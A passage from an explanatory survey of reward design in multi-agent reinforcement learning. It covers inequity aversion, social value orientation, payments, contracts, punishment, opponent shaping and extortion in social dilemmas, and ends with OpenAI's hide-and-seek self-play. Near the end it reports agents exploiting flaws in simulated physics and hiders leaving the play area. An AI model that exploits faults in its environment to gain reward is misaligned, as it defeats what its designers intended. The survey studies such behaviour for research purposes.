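The two penalties worked in different games. When all five agents had the guilt penalty, Cleanup groups learnt to have two members do a lot of cleaning, and the group's return was high. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but one envious agent among five was enough to preserve the apples, because it learnt to fine the others for taking too many. These fines used up much of the group's gain. With each successful fine, the agent that fines and the agent it fines lose a total of 51 points, the value of 51 apples.

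When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. Inequity aversion therefore seems to help partly by giving an agent feedback soon after a selfish act, long before the apples run out.

Envy can also lower one agent's reward without raising anyone else's. In a small test game, one agent could press a button that destroyed the other's remaining apples. Envious agents with fewer apples pressed it, although they gained no apples by doing so.

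Agents with a guilt penalty were easier to exploit in Cleanup than the prisoner's dilemma would suggest. Hughes and colleagues call them "quite exploitable", since cooperation required most of the group to have the penalty. An agent in the prisoner's dilemma can respond to defection by defecting, but one that cleans the river cannot stop agents that never clean from collecting the apples.

### Mixed populations

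Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much weight a person gives to others' outcomes compared with their own. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle. If an agent receives r and the others receive r̄ on average, the angle is θ = arctan(r̄/r). Equal rewards give 45°, and an agent that gets nothing while the others gain is at 90°. Each agent has a target angle θ* and receives

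U = r − w|θ* − θ|.

A target of 90° makes an agent altruistic, 45° makes it favour equality, and 0° makes it selfish. The 0° agents are actually slightly spiteful, because they lose reward whenever the others gain.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the group's total return and an equality score, which is 1 if everyone earns the same and 0 if one agent gets everything.

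| Population | HarvestPatch, return | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, return | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned a lot of reward, but most of it went to a few agents. Even when every agent is rewarded for leaving apples to the others, some agents still have to eat them. The agents split into many givers and a few takers, although all had the same reward function. McKee and colleagues note that in populations like these, the agents that do the work for the group keep doing it no matter how much the group's membership changes. This looks more like a fixed role than a response to their partners' needs, though only tests with unfamiliar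 partners could distinguish the two.

The mixed population with an average of 75° did far better in Cleanup and was more equal. McKee and colleagues credit its diversity, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the more moderate target could explain the improvement. Among the mixed populations, they found only a modest sign that a wider spread of targets helped in HarvestPatch and no significant effect in Cleanup. The evidence that diversity changes behaviour is stronger. Within a mixed population, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and more often left the last apple in a patch, though they still kept somewhat more for themselves than their targets specified.

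*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) found diverse policies across a wider range of incentive structures. Learning to respond to this diversity helped agents do better with new partners, but only in some situations.

### Social preferences found by evolution

Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary process to find the weights, which the designer had to choose in the methods described so far. Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a small reward network, which turned the recent rewards of all five players into an extra reward. The policy network learnt quickly from the combined reward, while the evolutionary process more slowly copied the more successful reward networks with small random changes.

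Agents that each had their own reward network and played with random partners did no better than selfish learners in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. The prisoner's dilemma shows why. With random partners, defectors earn more on average than cooperators, however common cooperators are. A process that copies the highest earners therefore removes the cooperators, even though a population of cooperators would earn three times as much as one of defectors.

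One solution was to match cooperative agents with one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators earn more than defectors, however common they are, if more than half of the games pair agents of the same type and the rest are paired at random. In the experiments, matching combined with individual reward networks led to very high returns in both games, but matching alone did no better than selfish learning.

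This answers the exploitation objection only if the matchmaker can recognise cooperators. Wang and colleagues ranked agents in Cleanup by how much they cleaned, which is a reasonable measure. In Harvest they counted an agent as more cooperative if it earned less than the group's average, but an agent could also earn less because it is bad at picking apples.

The other solution worked with random partners. All five players in an episode used the same reward network, which evolution selected by the group's total return, while still selecting each policy by its own agent's return. A reward network could therefore no longer succeed by helping one agent while harming the others. This method did as well as both matching and hand-designed inequity aversion. But somebody has to make all the agents use the same network and choose the group's total as the measure of success, so the method does not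 show how altruism could spread among agents with separate owners.

The evolved preferences also differed between games. In Cleanup, rewarding an agent when others received apples was enough. In Harvest, the evolved rule was more complicated, with weights of opposite sign, perhaps because the agents also had to prevent others from taking too much.

### Combining altruism with fairness

Altruism can lead to one-sided giving, and fairness alone may leave everyone equally poor. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine the two. (The paper has a 2022 conference date but appeared online in July 2026.) For two agents with positive returns, the combined value is

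U = (a·R_selfᵏ + (1 − a)·R_otherᵏ)^(1/k),

where a is the weight on the agent's own return and k controls fairness. At k = 1 this is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of k give more importance to the smaller return. Wei and colleagues describe k = 0 as the setting that ignores inequality, but by their own formula that setting is k = 1.

Suppose two agents can earn 8 points between them and a = 0.3. Under the weighted average, an even split is worth 4 to an agent and giving everything away is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so the agent prefers to give everything away. At k = 0.2, the setting used for Cleanup, an even split is still worth 4, but giving everything away is worth 0.7⁵ × 8 = 1.3.

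The same settings also work well in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3, and exploiting one is worth 0.01. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0.84 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent slightly prefers to defect and avoids being exploited. As with guilt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, but mutual cooperation is much easier to reach, because cooperating is the better choice once the partner cooperates more than about 5 percent of the time.

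The table shows results for two agents in Cleanup, from ten training runs per method. In the hard version, half of all attempts to clean fail. An agent counts as a cleaner if it cleans at least 50 times in an episode of 1,000 steps.

| Reward | Both agents clean, normal version | Both agents clean, hard version | Group reward per step, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
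| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

The most informative comparison is with the average reward, which already makes the highest possible total the best outcome for both agents. Yet agents trained with it earned 42 percent less than those with the combined reward, and always settled on one cleaner and one free-rider. Since the incentive was right, the failure must come from learning or coordination, as it did for the lazy agents in earlier sections. Fairness may help because it gives both agents a reason to try cleaning.

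The results are promising but narrow. Wei and colleagues tuned a and k separately for each game, and nearly all the experiments had only two agents. The combined reward also did best in Harvest, with 0.72 per step against 0.58 for the average reward, but this comparison used a single random seed. The newest method they compared it with dates from 2018, so we don't know how the combined reward compares with social value orientation. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) takes a related approach based on the logarithms of payoffs. On a logarithmic scale, raising one agent's payoff from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another's from 10 to 20.

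### How the reward type affects comparisons between algorithms

Researchers who compare learning algorithms usually train them all on one kind of reward. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, present 20 mixed-motive environments in which the reward can change while the rules and underlying payoffs stay the same. If πᵢ is agent i's payoff, the three options are:

- private: Uᵢ = πᵢ
- integrated: Uᵢ = πᵢ + Σ Dᵢⱼπⱼ, summed over the other agents
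- cooperative: Uᵢ = the average payoff of all agents

Dᵢⱼ plays the part of w, but it can differ for each pair of agents and in each direction. In an environment based on a joint venture between Sony and Samsung, Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff is 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's is 0.64. Two agents with these weights would fall on opposite sides of the 2/3 threshold in the prisoner's dilemma. The first would always cooperate, while the second would get 5 by defecting against it and 3 + 0.64 × 3 = 4.92 by cooperating. The more altruistic agent would end up with a payoff of 0, although its partner also places substantial weight on its outcome. (The environment itself has different payoffs and a continuous range of actions.)

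Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in every environment with each of three types of reward, using seven random seeds. Within each environment, an algorithm's rank depends on the type of reward. This is expected because the average reward mainly tests coordination and credit assignment, while the private reward leaves the conflict of interest in place. An algorithm that ranks first with one may do poorly with the other, so a ranking from a single type of reward does not show which algorithm is best at mixed-motive games in general.

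Scores from different reward types also need a common scale. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma gives an agent 3 under the private reward and 3 + 3w under the integrated one, although the outcome is the same. To compare reward types fairly, researchers have to train agents on the modified rewards and measure the results in the original payoffs.

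## Payments, contracts and influence over how others learn

A designer who controls every agent can make them all value one another's rewards. Agents with different owners usually learn from their own rewards, but they can still change one another's incentives. One agent can pay another, fine it, sign a contract with it, or behave in a way that leads it to learn to cooperate.

### Paying for cooperation

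Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma must pay the other an amount g whenever the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | g, 5 − g |
| **A defects** | 5 − g, g | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − g by defecting, so cooperating is better if g > 2. If B defects, A gets g by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better if g > 1. Cooperation is therefore dominant when g > 2. The players' total reward in each cell stays the same, because payments only move reward between them.

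This works because the payments are compulsory. If payment were optional in a single round, a selfish player would keep its reward, since it gains nothing by paying after the other player has acted. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) point out in *Get It in Writing* that gifting, where agents transfer reward voluntarily, cannot change a game's Nash equilibria.

The payment also has to fit the scale of the game. If all the payoffs are ten times as large, exploiting a cooperator brings 50 − g and cooperating brings 30, so g must exceed 20. A payment of 2.5, which was enough in the original game, would leave defection dominant. If the original payoffs are instead divided by ten, 2.5 is five times the largest payoff. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the threshold, because it depends only on the gaps between payoffs.

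### Exchanging reward differences

In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) argue that such changes in reward scale are common in practice. Demand shifts, sensors wear out, and people who give feedback change their standards. Their method, DRIVE, avoids fixed payments by having agents exchange the differences between their rewards.

At each step, an agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. (With several neighbours, each agent uses the smallest difference.)

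Suppose A always defects and B always cooperates. A reports 5 and B's average is 0, so the difference is −5. A ends up with 5 − 5 = 0 and B with 0 + 5 = 5, so DRIVE swaps their payoffs. If both always cooperate or both always defect, the difference is 0 and their payoffs stay the same.

| | B always cooperates | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A always cooperates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **A always defects** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

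Cooperation is now dominant, and scaling the payoffs doesn't change this because the differences scale with them. But the swap takes time to penalize defection. If both agents have cooperated so far, B's average is about 3, and A's first defection earns it about 5 + (3 − 5) = 3, the same as cooperating. The penalty grows only as continued exploitation lowers B's average. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that agents respond to systematic exploitation and not to single unlucky outcomes.

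They tested DRIVE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Harvest with twelve agents, and in the Coin Game with two and four agents. In the Coin Game, an agent gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. With a constant reward scale, DRIVE did about as well as MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. They then changed the reward scale during training in four ways: a steady increase, a decay towards zero, a stepwise increase, and an oscillation that repeatedly came close to zero.

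DRIVE kept its level of cooperation under the first three changes. Under the oscillation, cooperation dipped when the rewards nearly vanished, then recovered. MATE held up only in Harvest with the steady increase, and in some other cases did worse than agents with no payments. Altmann and colleagues did not retune the token value, so the comparison shows how much MATE depends on tuning, and fixed payments might still work if somebody kept adjusting them.

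Each change also applied equally to all agents. DRIVE compares one agent's reward with another's, so the agents need a common unit. They also have to report honestly. If B claimed an average of 0 after a round of mutual cooperation, A would lose its 3 and B would have 6. In the experiments the exchange is part of the program, so the agents cannot learn to lie. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation.

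### Learning what to pay for

An agent can also learn which actions of others are worth paying for. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called LIO. Each agent has a policy, trained on the game's rewards and any payments received, and a separate incentive function that sets how much to pay the others for their actions.

Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning have trouble learning to pay other agents. The payer loses reward immediately, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many updates, usually several episodes later, so the payment appears to bring no benefit within the episode. LIO therefore calculates how a payment changes the recipient's next update, and how that update changes the payer's own reward.

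The prisoner's dilemma shows the calculation. Suppose A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y, and A pays B an amount g for cooperating. Without the payment, B would lose 1 + x by cooperating, so a gradient step of size β changes B's probability to

y′ = y + β(g − 1 − x).

Raising g by a small amount therefore raises y′ by β times that amount. A's own reward rises by 4 − x for each unit of y′, because B's cooperation is worth 3 to A when A cooperates and 4 when A defects. By the chain rule, the slope of A's later reward with respect to g is β(4 − x), which is positive, so A learns to pay more.

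LIO subtracts a cost for the payments, weighted by α. The expected payment is gy, so its slope in g is y, and A raises g only while β(4 − x) > αy. If B learns slowly, β is small, and the cost can outweigh the benefit even when paying would be worthwhile in the long run, because LIO calculates the benefit only one update ahead. Yang and colleagues list this as an open problem.

In the Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door that opens only if others pull a lever. An agent loses 1 for moving. The best possible total is 9 with two agents and 8 with three, where two have to pull the lever. LIO came close to the best total in both cases. Ordinary learners ended up with a negative total, and learners with an extra "give reward" action succeeded only in some runs.

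In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent learnt to clean the river while the other picked apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Their combined reward was nearly as high as that of a central learner that controlled both agents. Later in training, the apple picker also rewarded shots of the cleaning beam that missed the waste. The cleaner rarely missed by then, so the apple picker had little recent experience of the difference between hits and misses.

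In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents learnt to cooperate with each other. But when Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate and defected itself. With the payoffs used here, a payment slightly above 1 is enough to make B prefer cooperating with a defector. A then keeps slightly less than 4 (5 minus the payment), which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and B gets slightly more than the 1 from mutual defection.

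LIO recipients cannot refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent misuse of this. A designer also has to set the maximum payment by hand. Yang and colleagues set it to 3 in their prisoner's dilemma, where a payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant. If the payoffs were ten times as large, the payment would have to exceed 10, so a maximum of 3 would be too low. In tests by Altmann and colleagues, changing the payoff scale weakened LIO everywhere except in the four-player Coin Game.

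### Punishment

Fines can make defection unprofitable without paying cooperators, but if imposing a fine reduces the punisher's own reward, each agent does better by leaving it to others. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) address this problem with APC, a fixed procedure that determines when agents punish.

Each agent first trains a network to identify which of another agent's actions would hurt its own reward most. When the other agent takes such an action, the first agent may fine it, and more harmful actions bring larger fines. Initially it always does so. It then tracks how often the other agent defects and punishes with probability

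1 − (share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defection).

If punishment has failed in three of four periods, the probability of a fine is 0.25. This saves the cost of fining agents that do not respond.

In a public goods game, five agents each decide whether to contribute 1 to a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back only 0.6 of its contribution, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If the other four each fine a defector δ, contributing is better when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In practice the agents needed larger fines. They always cooperated fully at δ ≥ 0.3, but at δ = 0.2 they did so only if imposing a full fine reduced the punisher's payoff by no more than 0.4.

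Tang and colleagues also tested four longer games. In Snowdrift, clearing a pile of snow gives every agent a reward of 6 and takes 4 from the agent that clears it. In Foraging, some agents can take a forbidden berry, which permanently reduces the value of ordinary berries. The table shows the group's reward from the game, excluding fines and the reward agents give up to impose them.

| Game | Full method | Always punishes defection | Untrained detection network |
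|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 119.5 | 31.8 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 438.8 | 60.6 |

Detecting defection was essential, but adjusting the probability made almost no difference, because partners that respond to fines soon stop defecting. The adjustment mattered against a partner programmed to always defect. An agent without the adjustment kept fining that partner to no effect.

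APC requires agents to punish, so it does not show that selfish agents would learn to do so. An agent that stopped punishing would keep the reward it gives up to fine others and still benefit from the others' fines. Agents that could choose punishment as an ordinary action mostly failed to learn to use it effectively. One rival method gave agents a bonus for punishing in line with the group's norms, but in the Coin Game its agents learnt to punish everything and collected no coins. Tang and colleagues also fixed the sizes of APC's fines to offset the gains from defecting in each game, so a change in the scale of rewards would cause the same problem as with fixed payments.

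### Binding contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues let the agents decide whether to accept binding payments. Before the game, one agent proposes a contract that specifies transfers of reward for particular states and actions. The transfers apply throughout the game if every other agent accepts the contract; otherwise, the agents play the original game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the contract could require a defector to pay its partner 2.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. The payoffs are the same as when agents pay g = 2.5 for cooperation, so both agents cooperate and each get 3. Without the contract, they would both defect and each get 1. Each therefore has a selfish reason to sign, although neither would have one to make a voluntary gift.

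A contract about rewards can also succeed where a promise to take certain actions would fail. In Cleanup, a selfish agent would not promise to clean the river for nothing, but it would accept a payment for each square it cleans, and an agent that picks apples would gain by offering that payment.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, if the agents can write a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts yields the highest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onwards, including states that the agents never reach. This excludes empty threats, such as refusing to clean under a contract that makes cleaning profitable.

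The proof holds even if the proposer takes the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can add a signing fee of 2 to the contract. B then gets 3 − 2 = 1, the same as it would get by refusing, while A gets 3 + 2 = 5. The total also includes only the agents in the game, so a contract among sellers to keep prices high could count as a success however much it cost their customers.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions about observation and enforcement. The contract has to depend on the state and every agent's actions, unless the next state reveals who deviated. Nobody can break a signed contract, because the program changes the rewards directly. Agents with separate owners would need a payment system or a court to enforce the contract.

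Christoffersen and colleagues report that their training method performed nearly as well as a central controller, or better, in games such as Cleanup and Harvest. A central controller can choose any combination of actions, so the method could outperform it only because the controller's training was incomplete.

### A principal that pays learning agents

A contract can also come from outside the game. In economics, a principal is someone who wants a task done and pays an agent to do it. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) train a principal to offer contracts to learning agents. The principal sees only the outcome of an agent's actions, and it can pay agents but not charge them.

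One of their examples has two actions. Working costs the agent 0.8 and leads to a good outcome with probability 0.9. Slacking is free and leads to a good outcome with probability 0.1. The good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal, and the bad one is worth nothing. If the principal pays b for a good outcome, the agent is willing to work when

0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b,

which means b ≥ 1. Paying exactly 1 leaves the principal with 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5 on average. Without a payment the agent slacks and the principal gets about 0.16. A principal that could observe the work would pay 0.8 for it and keep 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. Because the work is hidden, the agent keeps the other 0.1.

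In longer tasks, the principal offers a new contract in each state. The algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best policy for the current contracts and the principal's best contracts for that policy. If the task lasts T steps and is completely known, the algorithm reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium after at most T + 1 rounds.

Ivanov and colleagues then used neural networks to learn contracts for the Coin Game, in a version where a coin of an agent's own colour is worth five times as much to it as one of the other colour. The principal aimed to raise total welfare while paying as little as possible. It had access to the agents' value estimates during training, but the researchers tested the contracts on agents it could not inspect. For the same total subsidy, a simpler hand-written payment scheme achieved significantly lower welfare.

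This setting is more realistic than one in which a contract can specify every move, because the principal cannot see the agents' actions. The principal still needs a reliable record of outcomes, money from outside the game and a way to commit itself to paying. Training the principal also requires access to the agents, or to copies that respond to payments as the real agents will.

### Anticipating another agent's next update

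An agent's ordinary actions can influence what another agent learns, even without payments. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called LOLA. Later work calls the general approach opponent shaping, even when the other agent is a potential partner.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, with one number each for simplicity. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the next step it expects the other agent to take. For a small step,

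V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

If agent 2 follows the slope of its own return with step size η, then Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂. This step depends on θ₁, because agent 1's behaviour affects which changes are profitable for agent 2. Differentiating the last term with respect to θ₁ through Δθ₂ gives LOLA's extra term:

η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first derivative measures how much agent 1 gains if θ₂ rises. The second measures how much raising θ₁ strengthens agent 2's incentive to raise θ₂. (The complete derivative also includes the effect of θ₁ on ∂V₁/∂θ₂, which LOLA ignores.)

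Suppose the agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma many times. Agent 2 cooperates with probability p in each round. Agent 1 defects after a defection and cooperates with probability k after a cooperation, so k = 0 means constant defection and k = 1 means tit-for-tat, in which an agent copies its partner's previous move. Ignoring discounting and the first round, the average rewards are

V₁ = 1 + 4p − kp − kp² and V₂ = 1 − p + 4kp − kp².

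At k = 0 and p = 0.1, the slope of V₁ with respect to k is −0.11, so an ordinary learner has no reason to reciprocate. LOLA adds a term equal to η times the product of ∂V₁/∂p, which is 4, and ∂²V₂/∂k∂p, which is 4 − 2p = 3.8. This term is 15.2η. Even with η = 0.01, it adds 0.152 to the slope, which is enough to make it positive, and agent 1 begins to reciprocate. At k = 1, the slope of V₂ with respect to p is 3 − 2p, which is always positive, so agent 2 learns to cooperate.

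LOLA's extra term can encourage cooperation only if the agents can respond to each other's earlier moves. In a single round, the partner's gain from defecting rises from 1 to 2 as agent 1 cooperates more, so the extra term would push agent 1 further towards defection.

Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting and −3 for being exploited. Each agent could remember one round. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents behaved in line with tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time and averaged −1.06 per round. Pairs of ordinary learners did so 21 percent of the time and averaged −1.98. Both kinds of learner faced the same payoffs, so the difference came entirely from the learning rule.

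LOLA also cures the spiral that ordinary learners produce in the simplified version of matching pennies, where A receives xy and B receives −xy. The extra terms are −ηx for A and −ηy for B, which pull both players back towards the equilibrium. With steps of size h, each update multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by

√((1 − hη)² + h²).

With h = η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about half a percent per step instead of growing. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments on repeated matching pennies, LOLA agents played the equilibrium 98.8 percent of the time.

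LOLA requires the partner's parameters or an estimate of them. In the Coin Game, ordinary learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80 percent of the coins they took were their own colour. This fell to about 60 percent when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour.

LOLA also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner. When two LOLA agents meet, each predicts a step that the other does not take. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape the other without being shaped in return. It presents a version intended to remove the mismatch between predicted and actual steps. According to *LOQA* (2024), another variant, SOS, combines LOLA with a more stable look-ahead rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

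### Extortion

An agent that can teach its partner to cooperate can also teach it to accept a bad deal. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners paired together, which averaged −1.99, but the LOLA agent got about 60 percent of the gain.

The split can be much more unequal. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that they called extortionate. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose A cooperates with these probabilities:

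| Previous round | Probability that A cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only A cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only B cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If B always defects, A soon defects too, and each gets 1 per round. If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 of 11 rounds on average. B then gets 3 × 7/11 = 1.91, and A gets 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73. A's gain over mutual defection is 2.73 and B's is 0.91, a ratio of three to one. Press and Dyson showed that A can enforce this ratio whatever B does. B can raise its own return only by raising A's three times as much, and its best reply is to cooperate every time.

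An ordinary learner has no defence against this, because it only changes its policy to raise its own return. An agent that considers how the other learns could hold out for a better deal, since A loses three times as much as B from mutual defection. This may help explain why two LOLA agents did better together, at −1.04 each, than a LOLA agent did with an ordinary learner.

Foerster and colleagues also tested an agent that expects its partner to use LOLA. Against a LOLA agent it averaged −1.17 and its partner averaged −1.14, so trying to outwit LOLA this way brought no benefit. But they tested only agents that follow local slopes, and they note that an adversary searching more widely might exploit LOLA.

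### Advantage alignment

LOLA's second derivatives are expensive to calculate for large neural networks. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) avoids them by using advantages, which learning algorithms often estimate anyway. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for any number of agents. Agent i replaces its advantage at step t with

Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k)] Aⱼ(t),

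where j runs over the other agents, k runs over earlier steps, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping.

The inner sum is positive if things have recently gone better than expected for agent i, and negative if they have gone worse. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9 and there is one partner and one earlier step. Agent i now considers an action with an advantage of −1 for itself and +3 for its partner. If its own advantage was +2 in the earlier step, the total is

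−1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 3 = 3.86,

so the algorithm reinforces the helpful action. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −5.86 and the algorithm discourages it. The agent thus learns to reward a partner after good treatment and to withhold help after bad treatment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* reports a policy that closely resembles tit-for-tat.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models, aiming to make them cooperative and hard to exploit. The incentive to reciprocate comes from training, so the models don't need to be instructed to do it. The algorithm requires the partner's advantages but not its parameters. Developers who train both models can calculate these advantages, but an agent facing a stranger would have to guess the stranger's goals.

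### Inferring a partner's strategy in context

Earlier shaping methods often assume the partner follows a particular learning rule. Others separate the agents into ordinary learners, which update quickly, and "meta-learners", which update more slowly and observe the ordinary learners' updates. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) avoids both by training sequence models, which are networks that base each action on the history of the episode so far.

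Weis and colleagues train these models against varied partners. A selfish agent should cooperate with a partner that copies its moves but exploit one that always cooperates, so a model that meets both has to infer from the partner's behaviour which one it is facing. They find that the models learn to do this and then play a best reply. The models adapt within the episode, without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning.

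A partner can therefore influence this adaptation during the episode. If it retaliates against a defection and the model responds by cooperating, the partner benefits before the episode ends. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then reinforce the retaliation, which would be harder if the benefit came only after several updates. Weis and colleagues report that agents trained this way, each on its own reward, learn to cooperate without any built-in assumption about how their partners learn.

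Adapting within an episode also exposes an agent to extortion. A model that identifies the extortionate policy above and plays its best reply will cooperate every time and receive 1.91 per round. A designer who relies on this method has to choose the training partners carefully, because partners that always give in would reward extortion.

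## What agents learn from rewards for beating an opponent

The last two sections described ways to reduce conflicts of interest between agents, but a designer can also use conflict for training. Two agents play a zero-sum game in which the winner receives 1 and the loser −1. Both improve by playing each other. The reward depends only on who wins, not on how they play, yet self-play has produced programs that play Go far better than any human.

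### How opponents set the difficulty

An agent learns most from a win-or-lose reward when the result is uncertain. If a win earns +1 and a loss −1, and the agent wins with probability p, the variance of its reward is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 at p = 0.5 but only 0.04 at p = 0.99, where the algorithm has few losses to compare with the wins. A beginner playing a champion also learns little, because it almost never wins.

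In self-play, p stays near 0.5 as long as both sides improve at the same rate. Each new skill on one side gives the other side something new to learn, so the designer does not have to write a series of increasingly hard tasks. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) calls such a self-made series of tasks an autocurriculum.

A team at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step, every hider receives 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. The seekers cannot move during the first 40 percent of each game, when all these rewards are zero. Agents lose 10 if they go too far outside the play area,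 but they earn nothing for touching boxes or ramps.

The agents nevertheless learnt to use both, in a sequence of strategies and counter-strategies.

| Strategy | Team | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a shelter from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing into the shelter with a ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
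| Locking the ramps far from the shelter | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Riding on top of a box to the shelter | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. But the seekers learnt to push a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it across the floor. This works because the simulation lets an agent move itself even when it is off the ground, and a box it is gripping moves with it. Other agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and some hiders left the play area while shielded by boxes.

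The seekers earned a high reward by riding boxes to find the hiders. This is not goal misgeneralisation, because the reward required them to find the hiders, though their method would not work outside the simulation. Competition makes such faults in the simulation easier to find, since a team that discovers one gains an immediate advantage. Competition can also lead agents to close a fault, as when the hiders locked the boxes, but only if the fault hurts an opponent that can respond.

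The reward is a poor measure of progress here because both teams can become much more skilful while their average rewards stay the same. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learnt to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all.

To test how general the agents' learning was, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. On three, the hide-and-seek agents learnt faster and did better than agents that started from scratch or had first trained to explore. On a shelter-building task, they learnt slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though they had been building shelters over hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents could reuse how they perceived the scene, but that their building skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek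 to transfer.

### Evolving a reward that serves winning

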